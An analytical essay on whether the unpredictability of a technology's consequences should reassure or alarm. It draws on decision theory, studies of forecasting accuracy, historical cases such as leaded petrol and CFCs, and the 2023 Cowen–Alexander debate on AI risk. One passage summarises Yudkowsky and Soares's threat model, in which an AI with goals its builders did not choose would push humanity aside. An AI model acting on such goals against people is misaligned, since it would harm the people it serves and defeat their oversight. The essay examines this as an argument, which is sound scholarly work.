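# Does the unpredictability of a technology's consequences reassure or alarm?

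## What does it mean to say that a technology's consequences cannot be predicted?

People who disagree about a new technology often agree that nobody can foresee what it will do. Some infer from this that no particular disaster is likely and that development should go ahead, while others infer that the expected harm is high, or at least that we should hold back. The best-known recent exchange, between the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander in 2023, was about artificial intelligence, but people draw the same two inferences in debates about nanotechnology, climate change and nuclear weapons. Unpredictability alone cannot support both conclusions. To see what the arguments for reassurance and alarm are each missing, we first need to define "cannot be predicted".

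### Risk and uncertainty

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. Some people read it as a frequency in the world (a fair die shows a six about once in six throws), others as a degree of belief (a doctor is 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis). The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new medical device will either save 1,000 lives or cause 4,000 deaths, and that the probability of the bad outcome is 0.1. The expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 4,000, a gain of 500 lives. If the probability is 0.3, the same calculation gives a loss of 500. The break-even point is 0.2, so anyone deciding by expected value needs to know whether the probability is above or below that.

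The word "risk" can cause confusion here because it has several meanings. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) distinguishes five, all of which smoking illustrates. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can also be a probability, as in the statement that a smoker's risk of a shortened life may be as high as 50 per cent. Professional risk analysts usually mean probability multiplied by severity, and in this sense the total risk from smoking is very large. In decision theory, a decision is made "under risk" when the decision maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The choice whether to smoke is such a decision, because we know the probabilities of the various diseases well. In ordinary speech, risk is just the chance of harm, and someone who warns of the "great risks" of an untried technology is usually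 describing a situation that is not one of risk in the decision-theoretic sense.

The technical sense comes mostly from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. He thought there were three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to calculate it in advance, as with a perfect die. The second is to count cases. Nobody knows which house will burn down, but an insurer with records of many houses knows roughly how many will. The third is only to estimate, as a manufacturer does when deciding whether to enlarge his factory. His situation is so nearly unique that he has no set of similar decisions from which to calculate a success rate. He may still express his confidence as a fraction, but Knight thought it meaningless to treat that fraction as an objective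 probability.

Readers often overlook two of Knight's points. He thought counting and estimating differ only in degree, since anyone can form a class of "similar" cases if "the bars are let down" far enough. He also thought, with some reservations, that unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't call for different conduct in a single isolated case, since people, as he describes it, put their opinion into the form of odds and act on it. A champagne maker whose bottles burst at a steady rate can treat the breakage as a fixed cost, and insurance does the same for fires, but nobody can pool the losses from one unrepeatable venture this way. This is probably the part of Knight that matters most for a technology that might do harm on a world scale, because there are no other worlds to average the harm over.

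The British economist John Maynard Keynes went further in the same year. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) denied that every probability has a number, and even that we can always rank two probabilities. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would quote a price for almost anything, but a premium shows at most that the underwriter puts the probability below some figure. In August 1912 their rates for insuring against the election of Wilson, Taft and Roosevelt were 60, 30 and 20 per cent. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was certain of a 10 per cent profit whatever he believed about the election. Keynes also gave the example of a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds. He argued that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that whether to take an umbrella is arbitrary.

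Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy is only slightly so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, as are the price of copper twenty years ahead and "the obsolescence of a new invention". About such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know", but he added that we still have to act.

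The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey was an early critic of this view. Ramsey (1922) compared Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain a non-numerical height because mist hides how tall it is. The Bayesian school, which Ramsey helped to found, holds that a rational person gives every statement about the world a definite probability. On that view, Knight's "uncertainty" means that our evidence is weak, but it doesn't change the method of decision. The dispute is still open. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, connects Keynes's non-numerical probabilities with the interval-valued probabilities of modern decision theory, in which a range such as 0.1 to 0.3 replaces a single figure. With that range, the expected value of the medical device above could be anywhere between a loss and a gain of 500 lives.

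### Grades of ignorance

In the mildest case, we can name a possible consequence but don't know its probability. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of a nanodevice, built on the scale of millionths of a millimetre, that carries a drug to its target organ and releases it there. The device might have a severe toxic effect that comes to light only after many years of use.

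Suppose first that everybody knows what harm a technology might do, but not how often it will happen. Regulators are in this position with most new drugs. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a paper on how to assess the risks of the most advanced AI systems, uses liver damage as an example of a familiar harm. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, but they have to find out how likely it is with a given drug and dose, which they can do through trials.

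Now suppose that toxicologists also disagree about how such devices behave in the body. Some think the kidneys clear them within days, others that they collect in the liver for decades. The two views imply different probabilities of harm and, worse, lead to disagreement about what evidence would settle the matter. A two-year trial is informative if the kidneys clear the devices but nearly useless if the devices build up over thirty years. This is deep uncertainty, in which there are no agreed or well-founded probabilities and often no agreed model of how actions lead to outcomes.

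The problem is worse still when the harm that matters is an unforeseen consequence, one that nobody has thought of. Knight mentioned such events in passing, describing them as so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly blame anybody's judgment for missing them. More than a probability is missing here, because the list of possibilities is itself incomplete. Decision theorists set out a decision as a table, with the options in rows, the possible states of the world in columns and a consequence in each cell. *Decision Theory*, a philosophical introduction, gives the usual condition that the states must exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. Adding a column headed "something else" always completes the list, but nobody knows what to write in its cells. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, are among those who work on formal models of reasoning with such gaps.

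Finally, the options and the values at stake may themselves be unclear. The choice might be between licensing the device and banning it, or between the device and a better version of the ordinary drug. If the same devices could also lift patients' moods or report their whereabouts, it may be unclear whether that would count for or against them. A patient may also not know whether to trust the toxicologists. Hansson (1996), in *Decision making under great uncertainty*, uses "great uncertainty" for situations in which more than the probabilities is missing, and distinguishes four components: unclear options, unknown consequences, doubt about whether to rely on what others (such as experts) tell us, and values too imprecise to settle the choice. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, gives "deep uncertainty" as another name for the same thing. Keeping the two terms separate is more convenient,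 because one can lack both probabilities and a model while knowing what the options are and what one wants.

Standard risk analysis gives out well before this point. As Hansson explains, analysts developed it for well-defined dangers of well-known technologies, such as a bomb that explodes by accident or a chemical that causes cancer. They estimate how probable the harmful event is and multiply by its severity. Insurers have a version of this, which Carpenter and colleagues set out. The total loss over a period is the sum

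X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of harmful events and each Z is the cost of one of them. If events arrive at an average rate of two a year and cost 3 million each on average, the expected loss is 6 million a year. Both inputs presuppose an event that someone can describe. Without a description there is no rate to estimate and no cost to average, and better arithmetic does not help.

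Hansson adds two further obstacles for nanotechnology. People who fear or welcome future nanodevices have described only what the devices would do, not how anyone would build them, so nobody knows whether they are feasible. The effects of a technology also depend heavily on how people react to it, through markets and politics among other things, and past technologies may be a poor guide to those reactions. *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty*, part of a companion to the philosophy of technology, argues more generally that the necessary probabilities are often unavailable for technologies already in use, and always unavailable for future ones with a different basic structure. That "always" is strong, and a Bayesian would reject it and assign a probability anyway, but it would be a degree of belief, whereas risk analysts have wanted their probabilities to stand for frequencies or physical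 tendencies.

### Unpredictable in what respect?

Someone who calls a technology's consequences unpredictable may be thinking of their timing, the path by which they come about, their size, or their sign, meaning whether they are good or bad. Some of these can be predictable when others are not. Few of us know when we will die, but that is no reason to doubt that we will. A champagne maker can predict what share of the bottles will burst without knowing which ones, or through what flaw in the glass. A toxicologist may be sure that a nanodevice does some damage to the kidneys but have no idea whether the damage is trivial or fatal.

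The uncertainty hardest to keep in mind is whether a technology's consequences will be good or bad. Hansson points out that the good effects promised for nanotechnology (cheap solar energy, the end of major diseases) are as uncertain as the bad ones, and for the same reasons. He observes that enthusiasts and critics both see the uncertainty in the other side's predictions and play it down in their own.

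An argument that rests on one kind of unpredictability may not apply to another. Sometimes the path is unpredictable, as when nobody can describe how these devices would cause an epidemic of liver failure. That counts against the epidemic if it could come about in only one or two ways, all open to inspection, but it counts for much less if there are many ways. Sometimes the size is unpredictable, and the effects could be enormous. That gives no reason to hold back without some indication of whether the effects would be good or bad, because the enormous effect might be a cure. Someone who has no idea when a harm would arrive also has no grounds for assuming that it is far off.

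### Two arguments from one premise

With T for the technology, the argument for reassurance runs:

1. Nobody can predict the consequences of T.
2. Therefore disaster from T is unlikely (or: we should go ahead with T).

The argument for alarm has the same first line:

1. Nobody can predict the consequences of T.
2. Therefore the expected harm from T is high (or: we should hold back from T).

The fact that a technology's consequences cannot be predicted does not by itself show that the technology is safe or that it is dangerous. Suppose a laboratory has two sealed vials, one of harmless nanodevices and one of lethal ones, but has lost the labels and all its records. The consequences of opening either vial are unpredictable because people don't know which is which, and their ignorance has no effect on what the vials contain.

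One can fairly reply that if probabilities are degrees of belief, then "unlikely" and "expected" also describe what people know, so ignorance is relevant after all. But this reply needs a rule for turning missing evidence into a number, and premise 1 contains no such rule. Knight thought that a man who must bet on an urn of red and black balls, without knowing the proportions, has to act as if the chances were even. Keynes, however, denied in his *General Theory* that investors could justify their habits by arguing that errors in either direction are equally probable to an ignorant man (the passage is reprinted in *Keynes's General Theory, chapter 12*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2009).

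The decision to use a technology also depends on more than which outcome is likely. Suppose a technology has a 99 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. Disaster is unlikely, but the expected result is a net loss of 9,010 lives (990 saved minus 10,000 lost). Similarly, a high expected harm does not by itself justify alarm, because the expected benefit may be higher still, or doing without the technology may be worse.

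So each argument needs another premise to get from ignorance to a conclusion about harm, and usually a further one to get from there to advice. Someone arguing for reassurance might add that technologies whose effects nobody foresaw have mostly turned out well. Someone arguing for alarm might add that a large change to a working system is more likely to damage it than to improve it, or that the mere possibility of a great enough loss is reason to stop (an example of what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument). A person can agree that nobody can predict what T will do and still doubt any of these premises. The claims about past technologies and working systems are also modest forecasts, so anyone who relies on them gives up part of premise 1.

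## How well have the consequences of new technologies been foreseen?

The arguments for reassurance and for alarm both assume that nobody can predict the consequences of a new technology. Some philosophers and sociologists have argued that this is necessarily true. It can also be checked against past forecasts, though most of them were about which machines would exist, and far fewer were about how those machines would affect people.

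### Reasons in principle

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, because someone who could describe a future discovery in full today would already have made it.

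Popper's argument applies only to the content of a discovery. People can often expect a discovery, or know what it would be good for, without knowing its content. Vaccine researchers knew what a malaria vaccine would do decades before anyone had one. Popper said he had ruled out historical prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge affects history, and he allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what follows from a price control. Many questions about technology are conditional in this way. For example, predicting what happens to people who breathe lead from a new engine requires toxicology, which may already exist when the engine is introduced.

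In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have results that the people acting did not expect. He named several causes. People may lack knowledge or make mistakes, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they consider no others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change behaviour in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped to inspire the labour movement that improved their position.

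Interest and values differ from the other causes because they can keep people from predicting a consequence even when it is predictable. The fact that nobody foresaw a consequence is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have. Self-defeating predictions also complicate the record, since a warning that people act on will later look like a false alarm. Merton also cautioned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are undesirable.

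### How often forecasters have been right

Several researchers have checked the accuracy of old technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Each forecast named a year for a technical event and passed if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 passed if the event came between 1994 and 2006. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 per cent of forecasts passed at horizons of up to ten years and 14 per cent at longer ones.

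Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result for forecasts that looked further ahead. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s and including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1. A statement counted as entirely true if a suitable system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored higher (0.87) than those about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.65).

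Much of the difference between 14 per cent and 0.76 probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a failure if the event came far too early, whereas the other study counted a forecast for 2020 as true when the system appeared in 2001. Fye and colleagues also found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The success rate for an older set of forecasts falls in between. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, though forecasts about computing and communications again did much better than the rest.

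Kott and Perconti did not try to count the technologies that arrived without any forecaster having listed them, and they regard this as perhaps the most serious limit of their study. It is certainly the most serious one for this report's question, because a list of forecasts leaves out every consequence that nobody foresaw. The 81 statements they assessed also contradict one another in places. One author expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft. A high average score across all the statements can therefore be of little help to a reader in 1999 who has to decide which author to believe.

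Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed this literature for a grantmaking foundation and concluded that it is hard to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would be at 380 parts per million in 2000 is specific enough to score (the true figure was about 370). Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so a reader cannot tell whether they made a wrong forecast confidently or tentatively. And there is usually no baseline to compare the results with. Nobody knows how an ordinary newspaper reader of 1995 would have scored on Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, so it is unclear how much skill an average of 0.76 required.

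The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoids some of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored each one by the formula

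(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons the specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. The specialists even beat a formula that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, however, they did no better than the generalists (0.097 against 0.092), and the errors grew two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened.

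The spread of nuclear weapons is a political consequence of a technology, so this study bears more directly on the disputed premise than a count of working lasers does. But the study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose easy questions and that the period was placid. The forecasters had also had more than forty years to watch how governments behave around nuclear weapons, so their results are not evidence of what anyone could have foreseen in 1945.

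One of their results matters for forecasts of disaster. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because nobody did, but they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73) if somebody had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that, as a matter of logic, if the best forecasters of ordinary events are also the most dismissive of a catastrophe, the catastrophe will damage their record, and until it happens their record won't show the problem.

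### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting effects

The largest recent test concerns AI. A 2022 tournament included 169 forecasters, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting competitions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three standard tests of AI systems, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

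This is a poor result, though somewhat less poor than four independent failures, because the same improvement in language models raised all four measures. The forecasters also made the opposite error, overestimating progress in other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and such formulas are hard to beat on those questions.

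The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various risks to humanity by 2100. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives little indication of whose view of the long-term danger to trust.

These are all forecasts of what a machine can do, what it costs or how much of it people have built, whereas the arguments for reassurance and for alarm are about what happens to people as a result. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate an AI system's technical capability from its deployment and from the change it makes to society. They observe that much apparent disagreement among forecasters comes from mixing these up, and that few forecasts in the field have come due. A person can predict a capability correctly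 and still fail to foresee its consequences. Somebody who predicted in 1890 that reliable motor cars were coming might have had no idea of suburbs, or of the number of people that cars would kill.

The little evidence on this point is mixed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined one-year forecast for 2025 was about right on AI test scores, too low on the industry's revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters did best on capability and worse on the two measures that depended on customers and voters, but this covers only one year and a handful of questions. Other forecasts of social effects have not yet been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes one on the share of new hires at the top 15 technology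 companies who have a year's experience or less, with answers due in 2026, 2030 and 2040.

Forecasting questions that sound as if they are about social change may actually be about technical capability. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so wording probably explains much of the 69-year gap. If wording can shift experts' answers by decades, their dates for either event deserve little weight.

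Forecasts of a technology's effects are scarce partly because effects are hard to score. Kott and Perconti chose to score readiness instead, because whether an army adopts a weapon, and what the weapon then does, depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. That was sensible for a study of engineering forecasts, but it means that forecasters could score well while knowing nothing about the consequences. The premise of both arguments, that a technology's consequences are unpredictable, could therefore be true even if the scores are good.

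### Harms foreseen and harms missed

For harms, then, we have to rely mostly on individual cases. These are easy to cherry-pick, a complaint Muehlhauser makes about the whole debate over forecasting. Historians remember the warnings that came true and the dangers that nobody saw, but they have less reason to remember a warning about something harmless. The cases can therefore show some of the ways foresight succeeds and fails, but not how often it succeeds.

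In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand, using measurements of moonlight, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. He later lowered the figure to about 4, fairly close to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 best estimate of 3. He was much less accurate about the timing, because he expected industry to take centuries to make a noticeable difference. He also thought the warming would be beneficial, bringing milder weather and larger harvests to cold countries. Someone who relied on his forecast would have had a roughly correct idea of how burning coal affects temperature, but would have seen no reason to stop burning it.

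With leaded petrol, by contrast, people understood the harm itself early. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is a poison. After General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, public health researchers objected, and in 1924 several workers making the compound went mad and died. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that poisoning from exhaust fumes would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. He correctly predicted this social effect and how it would come about. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further study. American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Unpredictability had little to do with this disaster,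 which Merton's "immediacy of interest" describes better.

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had found the lead compound, also led the work that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe refrigerant in 1928. The refrigerants then in use were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, so they were a great improvement by the tests then available. But the stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Nobody in 1928 had a theory of how the ozone layer forms, let alone of how chlorine affects it. As late as 1973, the chemist James Lovelock and two colleagues, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic, wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism the next year. Even they did not expect the hole over Antarctica that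 British scientists reported in 1985, which depends on reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Popper's argument fits cases like this one, since nobody could have foreseen the harm before the chemistry was understood.

The designers of the Castle Bravo test knew what kind of harm a hydrogen bomb does, but they misjudged how powerful theirs would be. The United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, two and a half times as much. Their error was in nuclear physics, their own field. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

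The premise that nobody can predict the consequences of a technology is therefore false if taken literally, since Henderson predicted an important one and Arrhenius predicted half of another. A weaker premise is still true. At the time of the decision, nobody has a complete list of the important consequences or a reliable way to tell warnings like Henderson's from those that will come to nothing. Most people who appeal to unpredictability could probably accept this version, but it is compatible with the claim that one particular consequence of one particular technology is foreseeable.

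### Predicting the end without the path

The outcome of a process can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A club player facing a strong chess program can be nearly certain that he will lose, even though he does not know what moves it will make. If he did, he could play as well as it does. This answers the common objection that a forecaster should not predict a disaster if he cannot say how it would come about.

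Chess ratings put a number on this. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess, a lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The best programs are rated well over 800 points above an ordinary club player. The calculation can ignore openings and tactics because nearly every way the game could go ends with the program winning. It works because the rules fix what counts as winning, the program reliably plays to win, and thousands of earlier games have tested the ratings.

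Physics has many examples of the same thing. Nobody can forecast the weather for a given day next July, because small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, but it is safe to say that July in London will be warmer than January. Something similar is true even of some systems whose details can't be predicted by any shortcut. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, calls a process "computationally irreducible" if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to run all million. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that if one groups the cells into blocks and discards some detail, the blocks often follow an exact rule of their own, which may be much simpler than the original.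 They managed this for 240 of the 256 possible rules, including some that Wolfram regards as irreducible.

This may not carry over to the effects of technology, for two reasons. First, whether societies are irreducible in Wolfram's sense is an open question. *Governing the Rule Space* (Uricchio and Scagliola, 2026) applies the idea to the regulation of quantum technologies, but only conditionally, and says that nobody has demonstrated irreducibility for legal systems. Second, one cannot choose which coarse description will be predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for block rules that worked. With a new technology, it may be easy to predict that computing will get cheaper but impossible to predict whether people will be better off for it, and only the second question matters to the decision.

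Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, distinguish between predicting an outcome and predicting the path to it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. They do not claim to know when someone will build an AI that far surpasses humans or what steps it would take to defeat them, which they class as hard calls. But they consider it an easy call that humanity would not survive such an AI if its builders used anything like present methods.

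One objection is that this argument assumes its conclusion. The chess prediction is easy because we know the program's aim and have the results of past games. We have no record of contests between humanity and a superhuman AI, and the two sides dispute whether such an AI would have aims opposed to ours. Calling the outcome easy to predict assumes that nearly all paths lead to it, which gives a critic who thinks many paths lead elsewhere no reason to change his mind.

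Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their argument rests on the premises that would make the call easy, not on the label. Most of their book defends those premises, chiefly that today's training methods do not let developers choose an AI's goals, and that an AI with almost any other goals would have reason to push humans aside. That is a fair answer, but it means their prediction depends entirely on those premises. The distinction between easy and hard calls defeats the objection that one cannot foresee an outcome without foreseeing the path to it, but it does not support any particular outcome. An optimist can equally say that it is hard to predict the steps by which AI will change the economy but easy to predict that people will end up richer. The optimist, too, then has to explain why nearly all the paths lead to that outcome.

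## How does the argument that unpredictability is reassuring go?

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued that unpredictability is reassuring. He published the argument on Marginal Revolution as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Cowen was answering people who thought that advanced AI posed a serious existential risk, which is a risk that humanity will die out or suffer some equally permanent catastrophe.

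### Cowen's premises

Cowen starts from the claim that nearly all his readers have lived in an unusually calm period. The United States dominated much of the world, which kept Americans fairly safe, and no new technology changed life radically. He thinks AI will end the technological calm, and that American dominance is under strain too. From there his argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody foresaw the eventual effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
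2. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including human extinction.
3. People who argue at length about such scenarios come to think the future more predictable than it is. They also drift towards pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything hangs together.
4. The calm is ending whatever we do, so refusing AI would not spare us the uncertainty.
5. Earlier radical technologies did more good than harm, and AI offers large benefits.
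6. So we should go ahead, while working to make AI safe.

Cowen calls his refusal to back any specific scenario "radical agnosticism", but he accepts that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. He also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. This is consistent with his agnosticism, because a researcher can test whether a model follows instructions today without knowing what AI will do to society by 2060.

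Cowen's main example of a plunge worth taking is the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests it had a part in Europe's wars of religion. He would still take it "in a heartbeat". He adds some reasons specific to 2023, which are that AI might help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance, and that China might build its own version first if America waited. He also doubts that a civilisation too timid to face more intelligence would last long anyway.

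There are two arguments here, and one can fail without the other. The first, about what to believe, is that extinction is only a distant possibility because nobody can foresee the effects of AI. The second, about what to do, is that we should go ahead because the calm is ending anyway and AI has benefits. Cowen raises the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, rather than that a crash is unlikely, which suggests that he relies mostly on the second argument.

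Cowen also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He can expect a good outcome without knowing how it will come about, but the only general support he offers is the record of earlier technologies. He assumes, without saying so, that AI is like them in the respects that matter and so will also turn out well. Any reassurance comes from this assumption, not from agnosticism.

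### Hayek and the value of not knowing

At some point, Cowen writes, "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull you away from worries about extinction. He does not explain the remark, but the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that freedom is valuable mostly because people know so little. If we knew everything, including what we would want in the future, there would be little case for liberty. But nobody can tell in advance which ventures will succeed, so a society does best if many people try different things and others copy what works.

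In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) he added that we seldom know what we lose by restricting freedom, because nobody has thought of it yet. Someone who banned lasers in 1960 could not have known that the ban would prevent laser eye surgery and barcode scanners. An official who decides each case on its visible merits will see the harms he prevents but not the inventions he prevents, and will therefore restrict too much.

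This gives the argument for reassurance a reason it otherwise lacks for why ignorance should favour going ahead. But the official's calculation also omits unforeseen harms, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. Hayek knew this, and said that his faith in freedom rested on the belief that it would release more forces for good than for bad. Cowen's unstated premise is similar, and ignorance does not support either belief.

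Hayek's process of trial and error also depends on failures being survivable. When a firm fails, its rivals learn from it. If one failure could kill everybody, nobody would be left to learn, so his argument is of little use for judging the risk of extinction, though it may still be a good argument about most uses of AI. Popper's views fit Cowen's conclusion even less well. He recommended that governments make small changes whose results they can check and correct, which is hard to reconcile with taking the plunge.

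The Hayekian theme came up again that May in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen shared the programme's summary of his position, that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He describes the fallacy as going from "we can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine". The phrase "it'll be fine" is Alexander's paraphrase and does not appear in Cowen's essay. Cowen wrote that extinction was a "distant possibility", that the bad disruptions would be large in absolute terms, and that we should take the plunge. The paraphrase is reasonable for his claim about extinction but not for the essay as a whole.

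Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching the earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but it would be absurd to conclude that it won't kill us and isn't worth worrying about. He says he cannot find a strong version of Cowen's argument, and tries three. The first is that the base rate for things that wipe out humanity may be very low. But that depends on the reference class, because inventions have never wiped out humanity, whereas more intelligent species have (on his telling) repeatedly replaced their ancestors. The second is that extinction may be only one possibility among a hundred, but that depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The third is that perhaps we should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true, which is how some doctors reasoned in early 2020 when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread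 between people.

The starship example shows that we can't infer safety from unpredictability but, as with the unlabelled vials, unpredictability is no reason for fear either. We would fear the ship partly because we know that its builders can cross interstellar space and that we could not stop them. Chemists make thousands of new compounds every year without knowing all their effects, and this alarms hardly anyone. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in *My thoughts on AI safety*, on Noahpinion, that one can tell a story of unforeseen catastrophe about almost any technology, such as one in which video games become so absorbing that people stop having children. If such a story were enough to stop a technology, it would stop almost all of them.

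Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who replied to Cowen paragraph by paragraph, asked what counts as a "specific scenario", which is probably the most damaging question for the argument about belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 200 detailed stories about how AI might develop, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Every one is unlikely, but the probability of extinction is 30 per cent if humanity dies out in 60 of them and 1 per cent if it dies out in two. Agnosticism about the details gives us no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

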